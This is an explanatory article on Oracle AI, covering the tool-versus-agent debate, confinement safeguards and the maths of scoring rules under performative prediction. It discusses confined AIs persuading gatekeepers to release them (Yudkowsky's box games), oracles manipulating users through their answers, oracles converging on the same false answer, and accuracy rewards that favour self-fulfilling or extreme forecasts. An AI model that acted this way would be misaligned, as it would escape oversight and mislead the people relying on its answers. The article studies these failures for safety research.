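# Oracle AI: question-answering systems and safe conditional predictions for decision support

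## What is an Oracle AI?

An Oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", according to the usual definition, from *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012). A person asks a question, reads the answer and decides what to do about it. AI safety researchers have discussed the design for about two decades as a way to get useful work out of a system far more capable than its users without letting it act on its own. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

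The name is older than their paper. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate, credits it to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher among the three. The idea was already familiar by 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, opened his critique *Dreams of Friendliness* by remarking that someone proposes the strategy "every now and then". He added in a comment that Bostrom thought the concept might be important, so he himself reconsidered it every year or so, asking how much safety it would provide. Some authors prefer the term "AI-in-a-box", which emphasizes physical confinement.

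The definition specifies how the machine interacts with the world, but not how it works internally. An oracle could be passive software, or an agent with its own goals that can act only by answering questions.

### Genies, sovereigns and tools

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the oracle as one of several "castes" of advanced AI. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives his definitions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. Bostrom's everyday example of an oracle is the pocket calculator, which is superhuman in a narrow field and only answers questions. One of Grace's readers suggested industrial robots as present-day genies, and automated trading systems and self-driving cars as sovereigns.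 The last example is debatable, since a car that takes a destination, drives there and waits closely resembles a genie. Bostrom himself thinks the difference between genies and sovereigns is small.

The fourth caste is the tool, which Bostrom defines as "a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, started the discussion of tools in 2012 with the example of Google Maps, which Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 16* (2014). The software considers many routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting or ignore it. According to Karnofsky, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity given the data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays it and explains the calculation.

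Karnofsky did not want to classify tools, such as Google Maps, as oracles. The oracles he had read about were either hostile minds confined to a box or minds carefully designed to want to be helpful, whereas a tool has no wants. Bostrom's definition of an oracle is broader and includes systems that work internally as tools. Yudkowsky doubts that any system could answer very hard questions without goals of some kind.

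The castes differ in who takes the last step before something happens in the world, and with an oracle that is always a person. They are not levels of power, because, as Bostrom points out, each could more or less emulate the others. For example, someone who asks an oracle for the blueprint of a machine, and then builds it line by line without understanding it, in effect has a slow genie.

### Why restrict a machine to answers?

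An Oracle AI is appealing partly because it only answers questions, so the person who reads the answer still makes the decision. That person can discard the answer, check it against another source or postpone the decision. Physical confinement also removes many dangers, because a system without access to a factory, for example, cannot use it to make anything.

An AI that acts on its own has to prefer some results to others, so somebody must write those preferences into it, and nobody knows how to specify what people value. Stuart Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* makes the clearest case that an oracle avoids this problem. Armstrong imagines libertarians, communists, Kantians, religious groups and others each building an autonomous AI that they consider safe. Each group would have to build in its own values, so the AIs would differ wildly. If the same groups each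 set out to build a safe oracle, Armstrong thinks they would all agree that it should stay in its box and answer questions accurately.

Armstrong tries to measure the advantage with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest full description of a thing. Human values require a long description, so by this measure he judges a safe autonomous AI to be "many orders of magnitude" harder than a safe oracle. He offers no calculation and says that readers need not take the comparison too literally, so it gives a reason to expect an oracle to be easier to build but doesn't show how much easier.

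The argument leaves out two things. First, groups that agree on how an oracle should work may still disagree violently about what to use it for, and Armstrong grants that owners could use one for selfish or destructive ends. Second, a developer has to turn "answers accurately" into something that a computer can optimise. Developers have a well-developed way to do that for questions about the future, which is why much of the technical work on oracles deals with forecasts.

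### "What will happen?" and "What will happen if we do A?"

A forecasting oracle involves a predictor, which supplies probabilities, and a decision maker (a person or an institution), who reads them and chooses an action. Economists often call the decision maker the principal and the predictor an agent or expert. The decision maker can ask the predictor two different kinds of question.

Suppose that a town council asks in February whether the river will flood the town by May. The council can put up a temporary barrier or save the money. By the predictor's reckoning the chance of a flood is 5% with the barrier and 40% without it, and there is an 80% chance that the council will build. The answer to "Will the town flood?" is then

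0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.12.

This is an unconditional forecast, which gives a single probability for the event, whatever leads up to it. The 12% figure may be sound, and an insurer in another city could use it, but it is close to useless to the council because it mixes how the river will behave with a guess about what the council will do. It can even do harm, since councillors who find 12% reassuring and decide to save the money will face a risk of 40%.

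The council needs a conditional forecast, which is a separate probability distribution over outcomes for each action it could take. Here the forecast is two numbers, a 5% chance of a flood if the council builds the barrier and a 40% chance if it does not. The council then applies a decision rule, which is a procedure for turning forecasts into a choice. If the barrier costs 1 million euros and a flood would cost 10 million, the expected cost is 1.5 million with the barrier and 4 million without, so a council that minimises expected cost will build. The predictor can make this forecast without information about either cost or about whether the council regards floods as bad, which illustrates Armstrong's point about values.

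A conditional forecast can be tested only if the decision maker takes the action it assumes. A council that builds a flood barrier finds out whether the town behind it floods, but never finds out what would have happened without the barrier.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast of a 70% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong if the day stays dry. Rewarding good forecasts, or training a machine to produce them, requires a scoring rule, which is a formula that takes the stated probability and the actual outcome and returns a number.

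Forecasters do best by exaggerating if their score is simply the probability they gave to whatever happened. Under this rule, a 70% forecast of rain scores 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it stays dry. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 expects an average score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from reporting 0.7. Reporting 0.9 raises the average to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.70.

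Meteorologists ran into the problem early. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. His solution was to square the error. Write p for the reported probability of an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is then

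B(p, y) = −(p − y)².

The other standard choice is the logarithmic score, which Waghmare and Ziegel trace to Good in 1952. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

L(p, y) = ln p if y = 1, and ln(1 − p) if y = 0.

With these signs, a perfect score is zero and higher is better. Work on oracles tends to treat both scores as rewards in this way, while statisticians now mostly use the mathematically equivalent convention of flipping the signs and treating them as penalties, so that lower is better.

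The table shows how the forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 scores under each rule, with an honest report and with an exaggerated one. The expected score weights the score for rain by 0.7 and the score for no rain by 0.3.

| Rule and report | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, report 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Brier, report 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
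| Log, report 0.7 | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| Log, report 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |

The bolder report does better when it rains, but it does so much worse in the dry that honesty wins on average under both rules. Nor does this depend on the particular numbers. If the forecaster's true belief is q, a little algebra turns the expected Brier score into

−q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

The first term depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second penalizes the distance between report and belief, and it is zero only when p = q. For the log score, the expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting its derivative with respect to p to zero again gives p = q.

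A scoring rule is proper if no other report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. The concept in its present form goes back to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the zero–one loss as an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. It depends only on whether the forecast is on the correct side of one half, so a forecaster who believes 0.7 has the same expected score whether they report 0.7, 0.9 or 0.51, and has no incentive to report their true belief.

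The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper, but the log score penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Someone who gives probability zero to an event that then happens loses one point under the Brier score and infinitely many under the log score. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open scores its users with the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score. Language models learn to predict text, one word fragment at a time, by maximising what amounts to the log score.

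Another advantage of these rules is that they reward an oracle as much for correctly forecasting a disaster as for correctly forecasting a success. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, calls a rule symmetric if relabelling the outcomes doesn't change it, and values this property because whoever sets up the scoring doesn't have to rank the outcomes from good to bad. A symmetric, strictly proper rule seems to give a developer something Armstrong's quarrelling groups could agree on, a reward for accuracy alone.

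The proof that honesty is best assumes that the forecast has no effect on the outcome. In the table, for example, the chance of rain is 0.7 in every row, whatever the forecaster reports. The assumption is true enough for rain, but it fails for the flood, since the council reads the forecast before it decides whether to build. Hudson points out that forecasts of inflation or crime likewise change how consumers and police behave, which is known as performative prediction. If the report p can change the true probability q, the predictor can influence the term −q(1 − q).

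Researchers are still pursuing the idea in 2026. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues are developing it under the name "Scientist AI", partly through LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) examines how an oracle should answer when several different forecasts would each come true once announced. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses "oracle" in its old sense, and warns that even a system whose only goal is to minimise its prediction error has an implicit incentive to control the future and manipulate its users.

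## Does limiting an AI to answers make it safe?

An oracle can do harm only through a person who reads its answer and acts on it. Developers also lose little by isolating an oracle, since it can answer questions without access to the outside world. In 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell recommended building an oracle with no internet access and tightly limited answers, instead of a general-purpose agent, if people knew superintelligence was only a decade away.

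Some answers are also easy to check. Testing a proposed solution to a mathematical puzzle often takes far less time than finding one, and users can thoroughly check a random sample of other answers. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who expects the approach to fail, says in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that Bostrom recognises both advantages. Armstrong, who favours work on oracles, denies that confinement alone would make a superintelligent system safe.

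### Answers influence people

An isolated AI can still influence the people who read its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) expect most oracles to have an incentive to manipulate their users through the content of their answers.

A single false forecast might be enough to cause harm. The town council from the earlier example builds its flood barrier if the oracle answers honestly. If the oracle put the chance of a flood without the barrier at 14% instead of 40%, the expected cost of doing nothing would appear to be 1.4 million euros, just below the 1.5 million for building, and the council would leave the town unprotected.

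Honest answers can also change the world. Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool, only displays routes, but Gwern points out that countless drivers follow them, which changes the traffic. Software that picks the best route for each driver separately can make driving worse for everyone, and people in Los Angeles often accuse navigation apps of this.

*Thinking inside the box* reviews the possible safeguards, and Armstrong gives a shorter assessment in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. Physical barriers rate well because engineers understand them and can add as many as they like. Armstrong prefers simple barriers to clever ones. But barriers don't stop an AI from persuading people to release it. Yudkowsky tested this kind of persuasion by playing a confined AI and trying to talk other people into releasing him, although they stood to win $10 if they refused. He succeeded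 in three of five games. Five informal games with small stakes can't give a reliable success rate, but they are a reason not to depend on a human gatekeeper.

Developers can also limit how much an oracle may say. An answer restricted to "yes", "no" or "undetermined" carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits of information, while a probability to three decimal places carries about 10. Armstrong expects a tight limit to slow down any attempt at persuasion considerably. But users then have to ask more follow-up questions, and an oracle can still steer people through its answers, since a decision like the council's, to build or not, is only one bit.

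A third safeguard is to test answers at random. Armstrong suggests asking only questions that people could solve given enough time, then checking perhaps a thousand of the answers exhaustively. Testers should choose which answers to check after the oracle has replied, so that it cannot treat test questions differently. If all thousand are correct, the error rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. An oracle that answered a million such questions could still have given about 3,000 wrong answers. The test also gives no information about questions too hard for people to check, where a superhuman oracle would be most useful.

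Armstrong thinks such checks are probably too uncertain to rely on, and sees most room for progress in the system's motivation, meaning whatever its design or training leads it to pursue. Teaching a system to behave safely through reinforcement learning (training by reward) is easier, he argues, than writing down an explicit goal with the same effect, but the explicit goal would be much easier to check than the result of the training. A complete solution would amount to a friendly AI, and confining it would hardly matter. Armstrong still thinks oracles are worth pursuing, because partial improvements reduce the risk, especially when developers combine several.

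### Does answering well require an agent?

Manipulation would be less of a worry if a system could answer questions without pursuing a goal. Karnofsky proposed Tool AI in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on "Friendly AI", AI with goals that are good for humanity. The relevant part also appeared separately as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012). He argued that programmers can separate calculation from execution in nearly all existing software, and he expected the same of far more capable AI. He saw no reason to expect deceptive explanations from a tool, since its instructions are only to calculate and explain, not to maximise anything in the world.

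*Tools versus agents*, a response to Karnofsky, describes a hypothetical AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, one to kill all humans and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first plan, while a tool would display it and a person would reject it. This works only if the display makes the problem obvious. Gwern cites Armstrong's warning that a summary may leave out the drawback that matters most to people, or make the plan look as attractive as possible.

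Yudkowsky had argued for years that answering a question is less passive than it looks. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't feel that they are pursuing a goal, but only because they don't see the work that made the answer possible. *Superintelligence 15* quotes him as saying that an AI needs goals "in order to decide how to think". For example, it has to plan how to acquire knowledge and pick one answer from an enormous number of possibilities. Karnofsky found this vague and complained that it didn't address the analogy to ordinary software.

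Yudkowsky's fuller reply in 2012 challenged the analogy with a route planner. A route planner searches a map that people have already drawn, whereas a general system faces far too many possible actions to examine them all. He gave the example of Rubik's cube. After proving that some positions need at least 20 moves, people took about fifteen years to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer, which they did by inventing new algorithms. An oracle meant to outdo people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs.

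Yudkowsky also objected to the explaining step. Suppose a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, nobody can verify that it would work, and the users ask for an answer they can understand. The software then has to model the users, predict how each possible explanation would affect their beliefs, and choose an explanation on that basis. It is now selecting actions for their effect on people, which the tool design was meant to avoid. Yudkowsky still accepted that an oracle might turn out to be the best solution, but he thought that building one safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

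Yudkowsky and Karnofsky continued the debate in the comments, where they disagreed mainly about how far ordinary software is a guide to advanced AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, so it was hard to tell why it made any given prediction. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways of finding out.

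Later developments have partly supported each side. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, observed that AI developers were producing intelligent systems quite unlike minds, and argued against picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent by default. Language models then acquired very broad abilities from predicting text. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023), a forum discussion held 11 years after the exchange, one participant thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become much more general than the tool camp expected while remaining "extremely non-agentic". The participant had expected such general ability to require agency.

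This supports Karnofsky's view that an AI can be broadly competent without a built-in goal. It doesn't support his idea of a transparent tool, because developers can't easily see how a neural network calculates an answer. Training a model on prediction also doesn't rule out agency. Gwern had thought the danger of planning inside a tool was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, could imitate agents after learning only to predict text.

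Steve Byrnes (2019), an AI safety researcher, defended work on oracles while conceding Yudkowsky's main point that nobody knew how to build a safe one. He thought, without much confidence, that self-supervised learning (training a system to predict parts of its data from other parts) might lead to safe oracles without also leading to safe agents. A commenter replied that making an oracle that isn't secretly an agent seemed as hard as the other problems of AI safety. Byrnes answered that his post assumed a solution so that he could address a different objection, that nobody would use even a safe oracle. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

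### Agents outcompete tools

Gwern's essay makes the strongest case for that objection. Its argument is partly economic. People want results, and advice is only a step towards them, just as directions are only a step towards a driver's destination. Human approval also takes up a larger share of the total time as the machine gets faster. Suppose that software needs nine minutes to prepare a recommendation and a person needs one minute to approve it. Making the software a hundred times faster cuts the total from 10 minutes to 1.09, and the person now accounts for 92% of the time. If a human causes half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, improving the algorithm can at most double the system's speed.

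Human input may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players did well by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. According to Gwern, by around 2007 the outcome of games increasingly depended on human mistakes, sometimes as trivial as a misclick.

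Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always decline to act and behave like a tool, so with enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well. It can also do better by choosing which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to spend on a problem. Karnofsky's tool works with the data it is given. If it needs more, it can explain what data to collect and why, and people can gradually let it gather some kinds by itself. This precaution is workable but gives up some of the speed and efficiency that Gwern describes.

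Byrnes thought the competition argument favoured oracles. However capable a safe AI is, someone will be able to build a more powerful and less safe one, so society will have to agree on a stopping point anyway. He proposed stopping at oracles, with the rule that advanced general AIs may do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen". Outside auditors would have some chance of verifying compliance with this rule, whereas a rule permitting only "low-impact" agents would be vague. He also hoped that turning an oracle into an agent would be technically difficult enough to deter a rogue employee, though he admitted it might not be. If oracles turned out to be too weak, people could ask them for help designing better oracles or a safe agent.

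Someone who replied to his post doubted that the rule would keep people in charge. Some military robots locate snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers come to trust the robot completely, they are in effect carrying out its orders, and giving it a gun would make little practical difference. A company or government that profits from upgrading its systems would also have a strong incentive to argue that the rule still allowed the next upgrade.

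Gwern's economic argument has held up very well as a forecast of what developers would build. By 2023, another participant in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* thought that AI was heading towards agents by default and that preventing this would take coordination. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about new AI tools, noted in June 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each released a "terminal agent", which reads and writes files and runs commands for the user. When Meta released its own coding agent in August 2026, Willison (2026) took it as more evidence that a model's most important characteristic is now its ability to use tools over long sequences of steps. That November, he judged that half of the engineers he could observe were writing 95% of their code with AI.

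These products also weaken Byrnes's hope for a technical barrier, since developers can now turn a question-answering model into an agent by connecting it to tools and training it to use them. The evidence for Gwern's claim about intelligence is less clear, because agents still gain much of their general knowledge by learning to predict a fixed body of text, before reinforcement learning begins.

This shows that a safe oracle might lose customers to a riskier product, not that an oracle would be unsafe. How many customers it loses depends on the task. *Superintelligence 15* points out that consulting a person once a day would cause little delay, while asking for approval each time the AI reallocates its internal resources could make it extremely slow. A trading firm cannot wait for a person, but a town council with weeks to decide on a flood barrier can, and its members want to make the decision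 themselves.

### Honest answers to harmful questions

Even a perfectly truthful oracle would serve whoever controlled it, and Bostrom warns that people could misuse one that worked exactly as intended. For example, a forecast of where a city's flood defences are most likely to fail could help a saboteur as well as the city's engineers.

An oracle's neutrality makes the design attractive but also leaves it open to misuse. Armstrong remarks that the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is irrelevant to a safe oracle, which means that it would answer both men equally well. Clay Farris Naff, a science writer commenting on Grace's summary of Bostrom, thought that this counted against the apparently safe oracle and in favour of some autonomy, such as the ability to refuse a genocidal command.

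Developers could train an oracle to refuse some questions, but they would have to decide which ones, and the rival groups that Armstrong expected to agree on a safe oracle would start quarrelling again. Another option is to control access, for example by requiring several people to approve each question, as with the launch of nuclear weapons. One of Grace's readers suggested this but noted that it is hard to know whether all the approvers are honest. Governments have long faced such problems, and an agent that obeys its owner makes them worse than an oracle does, because the owner no longer needs other people to carry out the plan. Still, an oracle can be safe only in a limited sense, because restricting the machine's behaviour can't protect people from its users.

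### Would several oracles keep one another honest?

Bostrom suggests a partial remedy for deceptive answers, though not for misuse. Developers would build several oracles with slightly different code and information, and a simple program would show people an answer only if all the oracles agreed. Armstrong describes a similar scheme in which the oracles cannot communicate. A false answer would get through only if they all gave the same one, which he considers unlikely if the oracles are quite different, especially if their motivations differ and they know nothing about one another's motivations.

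Agreement among oracles is stronger evidence that an answer is right when their errors are independent. Suppose three oracles each have a 5% chance of answering a yes-or-no question wrongly. If their errors are independent, all three are right about 86% of the time and all three are wrong 0.0125% of the time, so a unanimous answer is wrong about once in 7,000 cases. If a common cause makes them all err together, a unanimous answer is wrong once in 20 cases, as often as a single oracle's answer.

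A shared incentive is such a common cause. If the same false forecast would earn every oracle a better score, each can work it out alone, without communicating with the others. Slight differences in code would not help, because the oracles would agree on what pays. (Scoring predictors against one another, so that one's gain is another's loss, is an attempt to change the incentive itself.)

Comparing oracles also works poorly with narrow answers. When oracles can write freely, two false answers will seldom match by chance. If they can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", two oracles that each pick a false answer at random would match half the time, and with only "yes" and "no" they would always match. Bostrom claims only that comparing oracles could "slightly mitigate" the threat.

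### What the restriction buys

Limiting an AI to answers prevents a kind of accident that now happens when developers let AI act, and it doesn't require anyone to specify human values. In August 2026, Willison joked that Google needed to catch up with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta at accidentally carrying out cyberattacks on other companies. A system that could only display text could not have attacked anyone unless a person had run what it wrote.

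Limiting an AI to answering questions does not give the reader a reason to believe its answers. For a question about the future, the obvious way to provide that reason is to reward the AI for accuracy, but the reward can create an incentive to steer people towards whatever is easiest to predict.

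## How can rewarding accuracy lead to manipulation?

When a bank predicts a high risk of default, it charges the borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives this as an example of a performative prediction, one that changes the probability of what it predicts. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is the usual example of a performative utterance. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that such an utterance changes the world instead of describing it.

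Here p is the announced probability of an event, and f(p) is its real probability once people have heard p and reacted. For tomorrow's rain, f(p) is the same whatever p is. For the bank's borrower, it rises with p, and for a warning that makes people take precautions, it falls. Most of the theory assumes that the predictor knows f and announces the p with the highest expected score.

### Forecasts that stay true once announced

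A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after people have acted on it, so that f(p) = p. Social scientists long disagreed about whether such forecasts exist. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the question to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in a 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and also Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used theorems from topology to argue that such forecasts can exist.

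For a yes-or-no event, we can prove with a graph that a continuous f has a fixed point. If we plot the real probability f(p) against the announced probability p, the fixed points are where the curve meets the diagonal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal because f(0) is at least 0, and ends on or below it because f(1) is at most 1. Since the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends the result to any finite number of outcomes.

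Breaks in the curve are common because people often act when a forecast passes a threshold. Suppose the town council asks only whether the town will flood, and builds its barrier if the forecast is above 10%. If the predictor announces 5%, the council doesn't build and the real chance is 40%. If the predictor announces 40%, the council builds and the chance falls to 5%. No forecast can be accurate, because any forecast above 10% makes the chance 5% and any other forecast makes it 40%. Asking for a separate forecast for each action avoids this contradiction, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives conditions under which a correct conditional forecast exists. However, the predictor can then influence the outcome by influencing which action the council chooses.

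There can also be too many fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the real probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term vanishes at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts comes true if the newspaper prints it, and an honest oracle could give any of the three. Heitzig points out that choosing among such answers "is an act" and proposes that the oracle report a set of answers instead. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one self-fulfilling forecast when moving the announcement by one percentage point always moves the real probability by at most some fixed fraction of a point.

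### When a false forecast scores better

Even a single fixed point may not be the forecast that a scoring rule rewards. Suppose that a well-known predictor announces the chance that a crowdfunding campaign will reach its goal, and that backers prefer to join campaigns they expect to succeed. Let

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

If the predictor announces that the campaign is certain to fail, the campaign still has a 10% chance of success. If it announces certain success, the chance is 90%. The only fixed point, where the announced probability matches the actual one, is 50%.

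Now score the predictor with the Brier loss (lower is better). The expected loss has the same two parts as before, one for uncertainty and one for error, but the announcement now affects both:

f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))².

| Announced p | Real probability f(p) | Loss from uncertainty | Loss from error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0900 | 0.0100 | 0.1000 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.2100 | 0.0025 | 0.2125 |
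| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0 | 0.2500 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.2100 | 0.0025 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.0900 | 0.0100 | 0.1000 |

The honest forecast has the highest loss. The predictor does best by announcing 0 or 1, even though both are false. Announcing 0 makes the campaign's real chance 10%, and announcing 1 makes it 90%. Both forecasts get the same score.

The log score makes false certainty too risky, but it doesn't remove the incentive. In the same example, the best announcements under the log score are about 4% and 96%, when the real probabilities are about 13% and 87%.

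A false forecast can score better than an accurate one even when forecasts have a much weaker influence on the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers in their model, the chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.25(p − 0.5), so each extra percentage point in the forecast adds a quarter of a point to the real chance. The forecast matches the real chance at about 77%, where the expected loss is 0.179. Announcing 90% raises the real chance to only 80%, but gives the lowest expected loss, 0.170. The difference is small, but a predictor that picks the best-scoring announcement would still announce 90%.

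Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Perdomo and colleagues call the fixed point "performatively stable" and the forecast with the lowest loss "performatively optimal", and much later work in their field tries to find the optimal forecast. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) observed that stable forecasts can be far from optimal and developed methods for reducing the loss directly. Perdomo argues that in a performative setting a good predictor has to steer. Influence can be welcome. For example, a collision warning is most useful when the driver brakes and the predicted collision doesn't happen. But a loss that measures only accuracy doesn't account for which outcomes an oracle's users want.

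### Why extreme outcomes pay more

Changing the scoring rule does not solve the problem, because any strictly proper rule creates the incentive. Let S(p, q) be the expected score for announcing p when the real probability is q. For a given p, S is a straight line in q, because it is the score if the event happens, weighted by q, plus the score if it doesn't, weighted by 1 − q. An honest predictor's expected score is S(q, q), which for a proper rule is the height of the highest line at q. The highest points of these lines form a convex curve, meaning one that bends upwards. For a strictly proper rule, the curve has no straight stretches.

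With the Brier score, an honest predictor's expected score is −0.25 when the true probability is 0.5, −0.09 when it is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0 when the outcome is certain. The corresponding log scores are about −0.69, −0.33 and 0. An asymmetric rule may give a higher expected score at one end than at the other, but no strictly proper rule can give the same expected score for every probability. For any probability between two others, at least one of those two must give a higher expected score.

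This affects even a predictor that never lies. In the bank-run example, an honest forecast has an expected Brier loss of 0.24 at the 60% fixed point and 0.09 at the other two. A predictor restricted to true forecasts would therefore never choose 60%, but its score would be the same whether the newspaper reassured depositors or ruined the bank. Without that restriction, the predictor would minimize its expected loss by announcing that a run is certain. The real probability would then be 94.6%, and the expected loss only 0.054.

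Convexity also explains why small lies can improve the score. Suppose the forecast for the biased coin is raised one percentage point above the fixed point. The penalty for error depends on the square of the gap, so it is only about 0.00006. The reduction in uncertainty is roughly proportional to the change itself and lowers the expected penalty by about 0.0013, over twenty times as much. Some small lie will always improve the score unless the announcement has no effect or the fixed point is at the bottom of the convex curve, which is 0.5 for the Brier score. At that point, a lie improves the score only if adding a percentage point to the forecast raises the real probability by more than half a point, as in the crowdfunding example.

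*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proved a general version for yes-or-no events. In one of its two models, the probability drifts towards the forecast. In the other, a confident forecast pushes the probability back towards one half, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home on election day. In both, no strictly proper rule makes the original probability the best report, unless that probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. Adding fines after an audit brings the best report closer to the truth, but not all the way. Chan found that a flat fee combined with audits does work, because the predictor can then gain only by avoiding the fine. But the chance of failing an audit has to depend on how far the forecast is from the truth, which the auditor may have no way to know. Chan also could not say how anyone would fine an algorithm.

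Hudson gives an extreme example of this incentive, citing an earlier remark that dead people are much more predictable than living ones. A predictor would need enormous influence to kill people in order to make its predictions more accurate, but an accuracy score would not penalize it for doing so.

### How wrong can the best-scoring forecast be?

Oesterheld and colleagues give the fullest mathematical treatment. They show that for any strictly proper rule and any fixed point strictly between the extremes, there is a world where that is the only fixed point but another announcement scores higher. They also show that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 the best-scoring announcement is not a fixed point, leaving aside announcements that give some outcome zero probability.

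Suppose the real probability of a yes-or-no event is a straight-line function f of the announced probability, rising by α points for each extra point announced. Under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast can then be wrong by at most α/2. If α is 0.5, that is 25 percentage points, and the paper's simulations show that an error of that size can occur.

At higher slopes the largest error shrinks again, falling to the 10 points of the crowdfunding example at a slope of 0.8. But as the slope approaches 1, almost any announced prediction becomes self-fulfilling, so the predictor can be nearly accurate while largely determining what happens.

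For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct exponential scoring rules that can in theory keep the error as small as one likes, given a limit on how strongly forecasts influence the world. But these rules weight mistakes very unevenly. For a slope of at most 0.5 and a permitted error of about 0.7 percentage points, a small mistake near a probability of two thirds counts about 360 times as much as the same mistake near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, which would make such rules awkward to use for paying people or training models. Where there are several fixed points, the exponential rules also still favour either the highest or the lowest.

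With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the influence is weak, the smallest error any rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the influence.

To see what is typical, they generated 1,000 random worlds with five possible outcomes and found the best announcement in each under the Brier score. They dropped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the average distance between the announced and real probabilities was 0.100, about the same as moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of these worlds, the distance was at least 0.138, or about 10 points. The announced probabilities were farther from the fixed point, at an average distance of 0.152.

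Errors of this size could easily change a decision. But the simulations cannot show how common such errors would be in practice, because the researchers made every outcome respond linearly to the forecast and drew the strength of the response at random. They also assumed that the predictor knows f exactly. A predictor with little idea of how people will react would find it hard to exploit their reactions.

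### How could a model acquire the incentive?

The mathematics describes a predictor that chooses announcements for their expected score. The usual way of training a model to predict doesn't directly produce such a predictor, as Oesterheld and colleagues explain. After each forecast, training treats the outcome as fixed and adjusts the model so that its forecast would have fitted that outcome better. It doesn't reward the model for having changed the outcome.

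In the crowdfunding example, campaigns given an 80% forecast succeed 74% of the time. Training moves the forecast to 74%, which lowers the success rate to 69%, and so on down to 50%. Training therefore arrives at the honest forecast, even though it has the worst expected score. In the bank example, the same process leads to 10% from any starting forecast below 60%, and to 90% from any starting forecast above it. The bank's chances then depend on the starting forecast, which is not ideal, but the predictor isn't choosing a fixed point to improve its score.

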